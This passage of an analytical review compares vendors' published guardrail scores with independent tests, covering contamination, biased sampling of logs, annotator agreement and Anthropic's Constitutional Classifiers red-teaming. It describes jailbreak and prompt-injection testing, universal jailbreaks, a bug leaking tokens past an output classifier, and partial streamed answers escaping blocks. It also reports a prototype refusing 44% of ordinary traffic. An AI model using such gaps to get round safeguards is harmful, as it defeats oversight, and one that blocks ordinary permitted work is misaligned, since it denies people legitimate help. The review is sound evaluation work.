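The drop Fomin measured doesn't estimate the drop in deployment. Fomin points out that the method understates the deployment gap when the datasets share a methodology, because the one left out then differs little from the others. When the datasets don't represent production traffic, the method can err in either direction. It also doesn't test the guardrail against attackers who adapt to it.

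Duplicates may have made the measured drop slightly too small. About 10.5% of the prompts, all harmless, had an exact copy in another dataset, so a few of the prompts counted as unseen had been seen before.

The AUC may understate how well the probes work, because it pools scores from 17 separately trained probes. If one probe generally gives higher scores than another, the pooled ranking suffers even when each probe ranks its own dataset well. The best threshold ranged from 0.01 to 0.73 across datasets, which suggests this happened. A deployer could correct for this by resetting the threshold on its own traffic. That would not fix the probe's weak ranking on BIPIA, a set of injections hidden in emails, code and tables, where the AUC within the dataset was only 0.655.

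These were also simple research probes. A commercial guardrail trained on far more varied data might lose less, and its vendor could show this by running the same test and publishing the results.

### Vendors' figures beside independent ones

Outside researchers have tested several guardrails whose vendors publish results. Fomin ran Meta's Prompt Guard 2 and Llama Guard 3 on the same public datasets as the probes. Harsh and colleagues tested Llama Guard 4. Kang, Chen and colleagues tested 19 guardrails, including Amazon's, in *POLY-GUARD* (2025).

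Meta's figures for Llama Guard 3 come from Microsoft's catalogue page *Llama Guard 3 8B*. Meta introduced Prompt Guard 2 with *LlamaFirewall* (2025), a set of security tools for agents. The Daily Pac's *Meta AI Open-Sources LlamaFirewall* (2025) reports the test result for Prompt Guard 2.

| Guardrail | Vendor's figure | Vendor's test | Independent figure | Independent test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
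| Prompt Guard 2 | Successful attacks cut from 17.6% to 7.5% | AgentDojo, with "minimal loss in task utility" | 48.5% of jailbreaks and 37.3% of indirect injections caught | Public datasets, at 0.4% false positives |
| Llama Guard 3 | F1 of 0.94, 4% false positives | Meta's internal English test, model responses | 97.4% of harmful requests and 28.9% of jailbreaks caught | Public datasets, at 3.0% false positives |
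| Llama Guard 4 | 69% recall, 11% false positives | Meta's in-house English test, model outputs, safe/unsafe verdict | 33% recall, 11% false positives | Four public datasets, prompts, safe/unsafe verdict |
| Bedrock Guardrails | "Up to 88%" of harmful content blocked | None named | 27% to 80% recall, depending on the domain | Poly-Guard, default settings |

Most of these gaps look like broken promises at first sight. Few of them are, because the two sides usually measured different things.

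The guardrail Prompt Guard 2 reduced successful attacks by 57% on AgentDojo, a benchmark of attacks on AI agents. This is hard to compare with a 37.3% detection rate for indirect injections, because the 57% figure excludes attacks that fail even without a guardrail, which make up more than four in five AgentDojo attacks. If Prompt Guard 2 is best at detecting the attacks that work, it can reduce successful attacks by 57% while detecting a much smaller share of all attempts.

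A vendor could truthfully advertise very different results for the same model depending on which dataset it chose, as Mozilla.ai's documentation page *Prompt Guard 2* shows. At the model's default setting, Mozilla.ai measured 97% recall on Gandalf, a set of password-extraction prompts, but an F1 of only 0.235 on a prompt-injection dataset from the company deepset. That F1 corresponds to about 13% recall if every flag on the deepset data was correct.

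Independent comparisons can mislead too. In Fomin's main table, the Llama probe caught 71.2% of jailbreaks against 48.5% for Prompt Guard 2, but it also flagged 6.8% of harmless prompts against 0.4%. When its threshold was raised to match the 0.4% false positive rate, the probe caught only 20.4% of jailbreaks and 20.5% of indirect injections, well below Prompt Guard 2 on both. Fomin nevertheless writes in the introduction that the probes outperform Prompt Guard 2 on indirect attacks at matched false positive rates, although the study's own table shows the opposite at 0.4%.

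Fomin's results support Meta's model card for Llama Guard 3 on catching harmful requests, the task Meta built it for. The model's low scores are on jailbreaks and prompt injections, which its policy does not cover.

Meta's own scores for Llama Guard 3 differ widely between two in-house tests. In the Llama Guard 4 card, which NVIDIA reproduces, Meta reports an English F1 of 61% for the new model and says this is 8 points better than Llama Guard 3. Llama Guard 3 therefore scored about 53% on the newer test, compared with 94% on the earlier one, although both tests used English text and had the model judge responses.

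F1 depends on the base rate, the share of examples that are unsafe, so a different mix of examples could explain some of the fall. The published rates for Llama Guard 4 imply that about 16% of the newer test was unsafe. If half of the older test was unsafe, Llama Guard 3 caught about 92% of the violations in it, and the same error rates at a 16% base rate would give an F1 of about 0.86. The rest of the fall, from 0.86 to 0.53, has to come from higher error rates. The false positive rate, which doesn't depend on the base rate, rose from 4% to about 14%. Harder examples or different labelling rules could be responsible. A deployer can't tell which test is closer to its own traffic.

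Harsh and colleagues found less than half the recall for Llama Guard 4 that Meta's card reports, although their precision and recall imply the same false positive rate, 11%. Different labelling rules explain much of the gap in recall. The model flagged 81% of violent prompts and 82% of those about suicide or self-harm, but only 12% of profanity and 19% of harassment. Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* lists the 14 hazard categories behind Llama Guard's labels, and neither profanity nor harassment is among them. Sexual content and hate are on the list, but the model flagged only about 30% and 33% of those prompts, respectively. Some of that shortfall may come from the benchmark's automatic toxicity labels, and some may be harmful prompts that the model missed.

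### Bedrock Guardrails, domain by domain

AWS has changed the form of its claim. In 2024 it said that the service could block as much as 85% more harmful content than the models' built-in protection, according to BigDATAwire's *Amazon Expands Guardrails Feature for Bedrock* (2024). That figure means little unless we know how much the model blocks by itself. If a model refuses 50 of 100 harmful requests, 85% more is a total of about 93, but if it refuses 10, the total is about 19. AWS introduced its present wording, "up to 88%" of harmful text and images, in March 2025 in *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces the general availability of industry-leading image content filters* (2025).

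Kang and colleagues built the Poly-Guard benchmark from more than 1,000 rules, which they extracted from over 150 policy documents, including the EU AI Act, bar association guidance and technology companies' codes of conduct. For each rule, they had language models with few safety restrictions write examples that broke it. For most domains, they then had a model lightly edit each violation to make it harmless, for instance by turning an attack into a warning about the attack. The benchmark has more than 100,000 examples, balanced between safe and unsafe.

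| Domain | Share of violations that Bedrock Guardrails caught |
|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 79.7% |
| Finance | 53.0% |
| Education | 43.9% |
| Code generation | 37.4% |
| Data protection (GDPR) | 35.6% |
| Law | 33.1% |
| EU AI Act | 27.1% |

None of this strictly contradicts "up to 88%", which allows any lower number, and Poly-Guard contains no images. But on this evidence, a law firm that read 88% as a forecast would be badly wrong.

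The test may be unfair to Amazon in other ways. Kang and colleagues, two of whom work for the AI security company Virtue AI, left every product on its default settings. Bedrock's content filters sort harmful material into six categories and act on a confidence level, and customers can make them stricter (AWS, *Configure content filters for Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*). Many of Poly-Guard's rules, such as a company's ban on accepting gifts, fit none of the six categories. A customer who wanted to enforce that ban would add gifts as a separate denied topic. AWS also released a stronger version of these safeguards in June 2025, which customers have to opt into (AWS, *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces tiers for content filters and denied topics*, 2025). The default settings may not include it.

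These objections mainly concern how high or low the scores are. The differences between domains are harder to dismiss, and they appear in other products too. Llama Guard 3 and the open guard model WildGuard have similar F1 scores on cybersecurity (0.82 and 0.80) but very different ones on finance (0.50 and 0.87). A bank that compared only their cybersecurity results would have had no reason to prefer WildGuard.

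### Contamination

A guardrail can also score well because of contamination, which means that test examples, or near copies, were in its training data. Public datasets are especially exposed because, once they are on the web, later models are liable to be trained on them. *M-GATE* (2026), a benchmark of grammar and translation, notes that developers can sometimes detect contamination afterwards but cannot undo it. Guardrails can be contaminated at two stages, since a vendor may take a language model already trained on public safety datasets and fine-tune it on the same data.

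Few vendors report how much their test sets overlap with their training data. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026), a paper on a compact guard model, is an exception. It reports that at least 21.3% of the prompts in the Aegis-2.0 test set and at least 3.2% of those in ToxicChat overlap with the training data. It also notes that a low overlap on its English injection test doesn't prove independence, because the scan works within one language at a time and would miss a translated copy.

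Suppose a share *c* of the test set was in the training data and the guardrail gets all of it right. If the measured accuracy is *m*, then the accuracy on the remaining items is (*m* − *c*)/(1 − *c*). With *c* at 21.3% and *m* at 90%, that is 87.3%, less than three points below the measured accuracy. Copied examples alone, at this level, would therefore not produce a collapse in accuracy. That would take much heavier overlap, or near copies such as prompts generated from the same template.

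*GuardNet* (2026) reports that a prompt-injection detector from the company Protect AI scored a perfect F1 of 1.000 on a test set that overlaps with public data, but 0.000 on JBB-Behaviors, a set of 200 prompts that the detector had not seen. *GuardNet* interprets the drop as memorisation.

Fomin's results for the same detector suggest another explanation. The detector caught 100% of password-extraction attempts and 73.6% of jailbreaks, but 0% of plain harmful requests. The harmful half of JBB-Behaviors consists of plain harmful requests, so a detector that catches only attempts to hijack a model would score zero there whether or not it had memorised anything. The detector may still have memorised the overlapping set, but its zero on JBB-Behaviors is poor evidence that it did.

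The same ambiguity affects tests with newly written prompts. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) tested ten guard models, including versions of Llama Guard, Granite Guardian and Qwen3Guard, partly on prompts that did not come from any public benchmark. It reports a 57.2% drop in performance on the new prompts and suggests contamination as a possible cause. Performance would also drop if the new prompts were harder than the old ones, covered other kinds of harm, or followed other labelling rules.

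Researchers could separate these causes by writing new prompts to an old benchmark's specification and having the same people label both sets without knowing which is which. If the guardrail does well on the old prompts and badly on the new ones, contamination is the likely explanation. A policy mismatch would produce errors in the same categories on both sets, as with Llama Guard 4 and profanity. Deployers should discard a contaminated score, but a mismatch may only mean that the guardrail needs a different policy or a second filter.

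### The vendors' case

Vendors have good reasons to keep using public benchmarks. Customers' prompts can contain personal data and trade secrets, so a vendor usually cannot publish them, and outsiders cannot check a score measured on private data. With a public dataset, a sceptical deployer can rerun the test, and most of the criticism in this section was possible only because researchers could do so. By contrast, Llama Guard 3's F1 differs by about 40 points between Meta's two in-house tests, and outsiders cannot inspect the examples to find out why.

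Public scores are less comparable than they seem. *Benchmarks & Model Cards*, Mozilla.ai's guide to its own library of guardrail results, treats two scores as comparable only if they share the same dataset version, label mapping, metric, threshold policy and test software. Mozilla.ai's software does not rank scores against each other if they differ in any of these. For instance, it never puts an F1 at the best possible threshold in the same column as an F1 at a threshold of 0.5. The guide also marks contaminated results. Its sample record lists an F1 of 0.91 for a deepset detector on deepset's own injection dataset, and marks the score as contaminated because deepset trained on that data. Fomin found that a detector from the same company flagged 82.4% of harmless prompts from other sources.

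Keeping the test examples secret but publishing the scores protects against contamination, but makes the results somewhat harder to reproduce. *M-GATE* takes this approach and releases only sample questions. Secrecy would not help with a policy mismatch, and deployers would find the mismatch harder to spot if they could not read the test.

Public benchmarks are more useful for rejecting guardrails than for approving them. A guardrail that does badly on a public dataset whose labels match the deployer's policy has failed a test its vendor could have prepared for, and there is little reason to expect it to do better on live traffic. A high score shows that the guardrail can work on at least one source of prompts.

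A vendor can make a high score more persuasive by keeping whole datasets out of training instead of random examples. This is quick for simple probes, since each of Fomin's rounds took minutes. Retraining a large guard model 17 times could cost too much, but its developers could still reserve two or three datasets from the start. They should report each result separately, because an average can hide a serious failure. Fomin's Llama probe averaged 82% accuracy on datasets it had not trained on, but it caught only 43% of the requests in HarmBench, a standard list of harmful requests.

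## The argument from realistic data: user logs, staff traffic and synthetic examples

Public benchmarks often don't look much like a deployer's traffic, so some vendors test on data from real use, or on data made to resemble it, and argue that the results will carry over to deployment. Whether the results carry over depends on whose use the data reflect, how the vendor selected the examples, and who decided which ones broke the rules.

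### Early evidence for production data

When OpenAI built its moderation service, a filter for harmful text, it showed early on that real traffic matters. In *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World*, Markov, Zhang and colleagues (2022) trained one model on about 90,000 public examples, a second on those plus 69,000 synthetic examples, and a third on both sets plus 60,000 labelled samples of production traffic. They tested all three on production traffic. The scores below are areas under the precision-recall curve, roughly the average precision across all levels of recall, so 1 is perfect.

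| Category | Public data | Plus synthetic | Plus production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.94 |
| Hate | 0.42 | 0.55 | 0.84 |
| Self-harm | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.62 |
| Graphic violence | 0.17 | 0.09 | 0.44 |

The last model also had the most data, but 69,000 synthetic examples had helped far less than 60,000 real ones. Production prompts were usually much longer than the public texts and often included worked examples for the model to imitate. The experiment varied the training data, not the test data, but if training on public text prepares a model so poorly for production traffic, a good score on public text is weak evidence of how the model will perform in production. Outsiders could not check the production results because OpenAI withheld that test set for privacy and legal reasons.

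A year later, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2023) collected 10,166 prompts for *ToxicChat* that people had typed into a public demo of Vicuna, an open-source chatbot. About 7% were toxic. Perspective, a filter for online comments, caught 2.7% of the toxic prompts at its recommended threshold. A small language model reached an F1 of 0.43 when trained on six older toxicity datasets combined, and 0.72 when trained on ToxicChat's training half. ConvAbuse, a dataset of abuse aimed at earlier chatbots, was the most useful of the six by itself (0.52).

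OpenAI's moderation service caught only 11.7% of the toxic prompts in ToxicChat. OpenAI had trained it on real traffic, but training on one product's traffic did not prepare the filter for another's. Some of the misses occurred because ToxicChat defines toxicity differently from OpenAI.

### What selection does to a log

OpenAI drew some production prompts at random and others with a strategy that favoured prompts its current model scored as likely violations or close calls. Every prompt in both samples was real, but about 3.4% of the random prompts broke a rule, compared with 40% of the others.

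Selecting prompts by score is a sensible way to find training examples, but it can badly distort a test. Suppose a guardrail screens 100,000 logged prompts and flags 1,000, and reviewers find 400 violations among the flags. They also check a random 1% of the 99,000 unflagged prompts and find 2 violations. Pooling the labels gives a recall of 400/402, or 99.5%. But each missed violation in the sample represents about 100 in the log, so a better estimate is 400/(400 + 200), or 67%. Because the sample contains only two misses, the true figure could be anywhere from about 36% to 94%. A vendor that reported 99.5% recall "on real production prompts" would be describing its sample accurately but probably overstating recall across the full log.

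ToxicChat has a milder version of this problem. To save work, Lin and colleagues treated prompts with very low Perspective scores as non-toxic without reading them, and tested filters only on prompts that people had labelled. A false positive rate from that set would describe only prompts that Perspective had already scored as at least slightly suspicious.

Sangfor, a Chinese security company, selects its test data even more narrowly. In *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*, Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe a system that updates the company's guardrail whenever a new kind of threat gets past it in customers' live traffic. They built a test set for each of six such threats from production traffic, and security staff added a few benign cases where the traffic contained too few. On misinformation about territorial sovereignty, the guardrail's F1 rose from 0.22 to 0.99 after two updates.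 On Aegis, a public safety benchmark, it rose from 0.863 to 0.867.

The jump is real, but the old version was bound to score low because Sangfor chose the threat after that version had missed it. The test set also doesn't show how often customers encounter such content. To check that the guardrail had learned more than the peculiarities of Sangfor's traffic, Ming and colleagues reproduced three published jailbreak methods. The final version scored between 0.92 and 0.97 on these, compared with between 0.71 and 0.82 for the original.

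Customers' logs also have gaps. Sangfor's traffic is overwhelmingly single-turn, so its tests can't show how the guardrail handles a jailbreak spread over ten messages. The test sets also can't include threats that nobody noticed.

### Employees, volunteers and players

Datadog tested AI Guard on a mix of simulated attacks and staff traffic, the latter taken from records of internal agents that investigate alerts, suggest code fixes and review security signals. In *Evaluating our AI Guard application to improve quality and control cost*, Mola, Guo and Potts call the dataset "statistically valid", but they don't give its size, the ratio of simulated to real records, or how often annotators agreed.

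The agents' records can include ordinary material that an attack script would lack. But employees of a monitoring company mostly ask about software, and few are likely to be attacking their employer's agents. A hospital or a bank would learn little from these records about its own false positives.

If nearly all the attacks are simulated and nearly all the safe records are real, a classifier can score well just by distinguishing simulated conversations from real ones, much as Fomin's probes could have recognised a password dataset by its system prompt. Datadog also adds anomalies from production to the evaluation set, which makes it a better regression test, but past problems will make up a growing share of the set.

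Public chat collections cover a wider range of people. Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) collected a million conversations for *WildChat* by giving people free access to ChatGPT in return for permission to share their chats. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (Hicke and Tomlinson, 2026) compared a larger release of WildChat with conversations from about 12,000 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot, and found that WildChat resembled the traffic of Copilot's heaviest users. By late summer 2024, users asked for generated text in 55% of WildChat conversations and 12% of Copilot conversations, while simple factual lookups made up 17% of WildChat and 49% of Copilot. Later WildChat data contain large spikes of prompts with identical templates, for tasks such as translation. If a guardrail wrongly flagged one popular template, its false positive rate on the whole collection could rise sharply.

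Copilot is only one product, so it isn't a standard for normal use either. Two public collections can also differ in ways that affect a guardrail's results. *WildVis* (2024), a tool for exploring chat logs, shows a cluster of prompts for the image generator Midjourney in WildChat and a cluster of chemistry conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M. A filter for chemical weapons would probably raise more false alarms on LMSYS-Chat-1M.

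Researchers then clean these collections for their own purposes. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026), a study of how chatbots fail users, excluded WildChat conversations tagged as adversarial or explicit. This suited the study's question, but a guardrail vendor that used the cleaned sample would lose many of the attacks and the legitimate but explicit conversations that a filter is liable to block by mistake.

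Lakera gets attack data from an unusual source, a game called Gandalf in which players try to make a model reveal a password. Pfister, Volhejn and colleagues (2025) released 279,000 of these attacks in *Gandalf the Red*. Players see the model's reply and try again, so the data include trial and error, which a fixed list of jailbreaks lacks. But every player wants a password and types attacks directly instead of hiding them in a web page or email.

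Gandalf counts an attempt as an attack only if it extracted the password, regardless of what the player intended. Suppose 100 of 1,000 attempts succeed, and a guardrail flags 900 attempts, including 50 of the successful ones. Its recall is 90% if every attempt counts as an attack, but 50% if only successful ones do. Pfister and colleagues argue that labelling by intent can overstate how well a defence works if it stops clumsy attempts and misses subtle ones. However, whether an attempt succeeds depends on the model and defences in the game, which will differ from a deployer's.

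The game doesn't produce ordinary traffic, and Pfister and colleagues stress that benign data must suit the application. They also count interrupted sessions as well as blocked messages. If a guardrail wrongly blocks 1% of messages, and these errors are independent, about 18% of twenty-message sessions will include at least one wrongly blocked message.

### Examples made to resemble real use

Vendors' reports can use "real" loosely. NeuralTrust built its jailbreak benchmark around its own taxonomy, with "industry cover-stories" for five sectors, yet says the scores reflect separation from "real benign traffic". The false positive rate is 0.6% for airline prompts and 5.7% for energy prompts, so the 2.3% average is a poor guide for an energy company, even if the prompts are lifelike.

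NeuralTrust uses live traffic indirectly. A language model helps find the guardrail's mistakes in production, and the firm then generates new examples of the same kinds of failure without storing what users wrote. This protects users' privacy, but the new examples can reproduce only the features of each failure that the process picked up.

AWS's *Generative AI Development Disclosure* is vaguer. It says testing methods "may include" "simulating real-world usage patterns and edge cases", which doesn't mean that AWS has done so for any particular guardrail.

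Two recent open-weight guardrails come with much fuller accounts. *Iris Content Guard* (Ovalle, Proud et al., 2026) presents a classifier from the AI company Reflection. The paper's own test sorts 3,195 requests into four grades, from clearly harmless through two grey areas to clearly harmful. The responses came from both ordinary models and models altered so that they no longer refuse. The classifier flagged 11.6% of the safe requests at its default threshold. The test deliberately includes harmless requests that look suspicious, so a deployer with mostly mundane traffic might see a lower rate.

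*Shieldstral* (Calvi, Sooriyarachchi et al., 2026) tested whether Mistral's guardrail could apply policies that were new to it. A language model wrote pairs of texts, one violating the policy being tested and the other violating a neighbouring policy. For example, one text might describe a physical assault and the other a kidnapping, and the guardrail would be asked about physical violence both times. A good score shows that the guardrail can tell similar harms apart. It gives little indication of how often the guardrail wrongly flags harmless messages, because the negative examples are harmful too.

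Calvi and colleagues also tested adding generated examples to the training data. F1 rose from 0.61 to 0.84 on a generated validation set but fell from 0.885 to 0.871 on Aegis v2, a public dataset. The generated data had taught the model a skill that raised its score on the generated test but not on Aegis. The finished guardrail, which blends several versions of the model, recovered most of the loss on Aegis and scored 0.91 on the final policy test. On a test from Reflection, a competitor, it scored 0.74 on requests and 0.71 on responses under Reflection's own policy. That policy has 14 categories, whereas in Mistral's test the model answers one question at a time. Still, a deployer who had seen only one of these synthetic tests could have badly misjudged the guardrail.

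Synthetic examples can be harder than real ones. *NodeSyn* (2026) reports that one guard model passed 14% of queries written by people as safe, but 56% of the paper's synthetic queries. A vendor that tested on similar synthetic queries might understate its product's recall on everyday violations.

### Who decided what was harmful

A test made entirely of real messages can still have unrealistic labels. If the annotators applied a different policy from the deployer's, or applied that policy carelessly, the measured error rates will be wrong.

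Vendors often cite agreement between annotators as evidence of quality, but the raw percentage can mislead. On a trial set of 720 ToxicChat prompts, annotators agreed 96.1% of the time. Only 7.2% of the prompts were toxic, so two people who each labelled 7.2% of prompts toxic at random would agree about 86.6% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ the agreement expected by chance, then

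κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ)/(1 − *p*ₑ)

This gives a kappa of about 0.71, treating the 96.1% as agreement between pairs. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

In *CourtGuard*, three annotators labelled responses to various jailbreaks. They were unanimous on 92% of responses to DAN and 93% of responses to PAIR, but kappa was 0.53 for DAN and 0.89 for PAIR. They were unanimous on only 64% of responses to a third method, Puzzler.

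Agreement between annotators also varies by type of harm. *Granite Guardian* (Padhi, Nagireddy and colleagues, 2024) reports that three people labelled each item for IBM's first Granite Guardian models. Agreement on prompts was 0.89 for unethical behaviour but 0.73 for jailbreaking, the lowest of any category. IBM used these labels for training, but a test labelled the same way would be least reliable for jailbreaking, which many guardrails are sold to stop. All 18 annotators that IBM lists were based in the United States, so their sense of what counts as offensive may not match that of customers elsewhere.

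OpenAI found that overall agreement was a poor way to audit annotators, because correct labels on the many harmless items make mistakes on the few harmful ones hard to see. For each category, its auditors instead checked ten items labelled as violations and ten that the model scored above 50%.

Many vendors now use language models as annotators. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) found that pairs of these models disagreed on 10–20% of items in BeaverTails, a public safety dataset. Reflection used a panel of models to label training data, and the panel matched the majority view of three people on 88% of requests and 83% of responses. A separate panel of three models labelled the test responses.

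Builders of test sets often discard items when the models labeling them disagree. *BabelSafe* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, kept an item only if at least four of five models gave it the same label. Human annotators still agreed with these labels only 81.6% of the time on average. Discarding disputed items also makes a test easier. If a guardrail misclassifies 5% of clear cases and 30% of disputed ones, and 15% of traffic is disputed, its overall error rate is 8.75%, but its error rate on a test without disputed cases would be 5%.

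Such filtering raised the Reflection guardrail's average F1 on public benchmarks from 0.82 to 0.94. Ovalle and colleagues removed the 16% of requests whose original labels two language models both judged to conflict with Reflection's policy. The higher score is more relevant to a deployer who adopts that policy, provided the two models applied it correctly. Most of the removed requests had been labeled harmful, so the lower score is more relevant to a deployer with a stricter policy.

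The risk is greatest when the guardrail and the test labels share the same mistakes. Suppose a test has 1,000 messages, 100 of them harmful, and the model that labels them calls 5 harmful messages safe and 18 safe ones harmful. A perfect guardrail would appear to have 84% recall (95 of 113). A guardrail that had learned the labelling model's mistakes would appear to have 100% recall and no false positives, although its true recall is 95% and its true false positive rate is 2%.

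The same thing can happen when one model writes the examples and labels them according to what they were intended to show. To guard against this, Mistral had a second model check every item in its policy test, and chose a writer and checker that were both different from the models that had produced the training data. This would catch many errors, but not those the models share.

### When synthetic data are the better choice

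Despite these problems, some tests need synthetic examples. Markov and colleagues found hateful threats in only 0.017% of sampled user prompts, too rare to collect in useful numbers by random sampling. Synthetic examples can also cover a new product with no traffic yet, or a harm that no customer has encountered, and a vendor can publish them without exposing anyone's conversations. They also allow controlled comparisons. For new categories of harm, Sangfor trains its guardrail on harmful and harmless requests about the same subject, such as help with gambling and advice against it, so that the guardrail can't tell them apart by topic alone.

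A vendor can test whether its synthetic examples can substitute for real ones. *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks* (2026) describes one such check, for a study of chatbots. The researchers had language models rewrite 200 harmful posts from the forum 4chan, kept the 184 rewrites that a moderation filter still classed as harmful, and found no significant difference between the real and rewritten versions in their tests. With 184 pairs, the tests could have missed a moderate difference. If the two versions gave different results in a fifth of the pairs, the margin of error on the difference would be about 6.5 percentage points. A rewritten post also keeps the ideas of the original, so the check is only weak evidence about examples that a model writes from scratch.

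A more convincing check would start with real violations from the kind of deployment the vendor has in mind. The vendor shouldn't look for them only among the items its guardrail flagged, since recall would then be 100% by construction. People who don't know which examples are synthetic should label the real and synthetic sets under the same policy, and the vendor should run the guardrail on both at the same threshold. With 150 real violations and a measured recall of 80%, the margin of error would be about 6 points, small enough to show that a synthetic test reporting 95% overstates recall. The false positive rate needs a separate check on a random sample of ordinary traffic, which is much easier to collect than real violations.

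Some vendors leave part of this work to the customer. Reflection advises deployers to set thresholds on a labelled sample of their own conversations, because false positive rates in production may differ from those in its test. Lakera asks prospective customers for representative data from their applications and warns that open datasets can contain wrong labels. If customers can't use their own data, Lakera suggests "quality test data", but they still have to judge whether someone else's examples resemble their traffic.

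## Whether the system tested is the system deployed

Even a test on a deployer's own traffic can mislead if the vendor tested a different system from the one the deployer runs. Error rates are specific to a configuration: the guardrail's version, threshold and policy, the text that reaches it, and the model behind it. Vendors often have good reasons to change these after a test, and deployers change them again when they install the product.

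### Three systems in one paper

Anthropic's first paper on its classifier guardrail, *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, January 2025), reports results from three configurations that are easy to confuse. The guardrail has two classifiers, one for users' inputs and one for the model's outputs. The researchers trained both on examples that language models wrote from a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content.

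Anthropic first tested a prototype covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It invited 405 people to extract answers to ten forbidden questions and offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that worked on all of them. About 183 actively took part, spending an estimated 3,000 hours or more (the central estimate was 4,720). None of their 113 reports answered all ten questions in even half the detail that an unrestricted model would give. But the researchers had designed the prototype for robustness above all, and it refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's public chatbot.

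The researchers later built a more practical system that covered only chemical weapons. On a random sample of 5,000 Claude.ai conversations, it raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 conversations. They tested its resistance to jailbreaks with automated attacks. They also built a third system by applying the newer methods to the prototype's original rules.

| | Prototype | Updated, same rules | Chemical weapons only |
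|---|---|---|---|
| Classifiers built from | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
| Test against attacks | People, for 3,000 hours or more | Sample of prompts from the human test | Automated attacks |
| Refusals on Claude.ai | About 44% of traffic | About 1.74% false positives | 0.38 points above the model alone |

Constitutional Classifiers reports results for two different systems. The first withstood over 3,000 hours of human red teaming but refused 44% of ordinary traffic. The second added only 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate, but it had different rules and faced no human attackers in the paper. A summary that credits one system with both the red-teaming result and the small rise in refusals would therefore be wrong. The two refusal figures also measure different things, since 44% is a share of all traffic and 0.38 points is an increase over the unguarded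 model.

Anthropic discloses that the red-teaming result and the refusal figure come from different versions of the system. The paper's abstract attributes the first to an "early" system and the second to "enhanced" classifiers, and Anthropic's public summary, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), also distinguishes the prototype from the updated version. The successor paper, *Constitutional Classifiers++*, reports both measures for one system.

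Tests of the system in the middle column give the merged claim some support. When the researchers ran a random tenth of the red-teaming prompts against that system, fewer succeeded than against the prototype. But the red-teamers had written those prompts to beat the prototype and had no chance to adapt to the new version. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that the result may therefore not be fully representative.

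In February 2025, Anthropic put a chemical-weapons version online for a week and let people attack it. Anthropic counted 339 serious participants and about 3,700 hours of effort. Four people got through all eight questions, one of them with what Anthropic judged to be a universal jailbreak. Anthropic doesn't say whether this was exactly the system with the 0.38-point rise. The demo also gave participants quick automated feedback, which made it easier to attack than a real deployment. The result therefore can't show that lowering the refusal rate weakened the defence, but it is a good reason not to assume that the prototype's record applies to the later system.

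### What the 0.38 points cover

Anthropic describes the 0.38-point rise as not statistically significant, but the classifiers may still have added refusals. If they caused all 19 extra refusals, the usual approximation gives a range of about 0.2 to 0.55 points.

The figure also depends on the thresholds. Sharma and colleagues chose the ones that caught the most jailbreaks while meeting several limits on false positives, including a rise of no more than 0.5 points on multi-turn WildChat conversations. In this case, a limit set on public chats carried over well to Claude.ai as a whole.

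The result for general traffic carried over less well to chemistry. The same chemical-weapons system wrongly flagged 1.50% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, and 26.05% of those in GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. A university that used these classifiers for its chemistry students would badly underestimate refusals if it relied on the 0.38-point rise measured on general traffic. Exam questions aren't typical traffic either, so the researchers also tested 1,000 chemistry-related chats from WildChat. The model alone refused 3.6% of them, and the classifiers blocked a further 3.4%, about nine times the rise on general traffic.

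The researchers found that larger classifiers generally produced fewer false positives on the exam questions at the same level of robustness. A vendor that switched to a smaller classifier to save money might therefore wrongly block more of chemists' questions, even if its overall refusal rate hardly changed.

The code that connects a classifier to the model is part of the configuration too. During the human red teaming, one report at first looked like a universal jailbreak. The output classifier had flagged the harmful answers correctly, but a software error let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after each flag.

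Tests can also differ from deployment because chatbots show answers as they write them, so users may see part of an answer before it is blocked. In one automated test, Sharma and colleagues gave the chemical-weapons system 10,000 complete answers to jailbreak prompts, and it blocked 96.7% of the attempts. They then cut the answers off where the output classifier would have stopped them in live use, and found that 117 had already revealed harmful information. A test on complete answers would count those 117 as blocked. Adding them to the 330 that the system failed to block raises the share of attempts that could have revealed harmful information from 3.3% to about 4.5%.

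### Which component refused

Tests of a model with a guardrail often count every refusal as a success for the guardrail, although the model may have refused without it. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (Zhang, Guan and colleagues, 2026) separates the refusals the guardrail caused from those the model made on its own.

Their method is simple. WildGuard, the guardrail in the main experiment, screened each prompt before the model saw it. When it blocked a prompt, the software returned a fixed message and never asked the model for an answer. The researchers counted exact copies of that message as guardrail blocks. They then had a language model judge which of the other responses were refusals, and counted those as the model's own. The two groups can't overlap, so

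guardrail's share = guardrail blocks / (guardrail blocks + model refusals)

One evaluation tested the WildGuard filter with two open-weight models, InternVL3-8B and Pixtral-12B, using 100 harmful prompts at a time. It measured WildGuard's share of all the prompts that were either blocked by the filter or refused by the model. When the text that WildGuard received contained none of the harmful request, it blocked nothing, for a share of 0%. When it received the attacker's message as sent, it blocked 28 to 30 prompts and the models refused another 34 to 44, for a share of 41% to 45%. When it received the plain request that the attacker had disguised, it blocked 98 and the model refused about one, for a share of 99%.

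No deployed guardrail could get the 99% result, because an attacker sends only the disguised request. But a tester can supply the plain version by accident if the benchmark stores both in the same record. The mistake makes a guardrail look far more useful than it is. WildGuard cut the number of successful attacks by 38 to 59 per 100 when it read the plain request, but by only 9 to 20 when it read what the attacker sent.

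It isn't clear how common this mistake is. Zhang and colleagues inspected four other sets of test software and one benchmark, and found that the way these store attacks often makes the mistake easy to make. But the only inflated results they identified were their own, from an earlier round of testing. They describe the problem as a hazard in the software, not as a widespread error.

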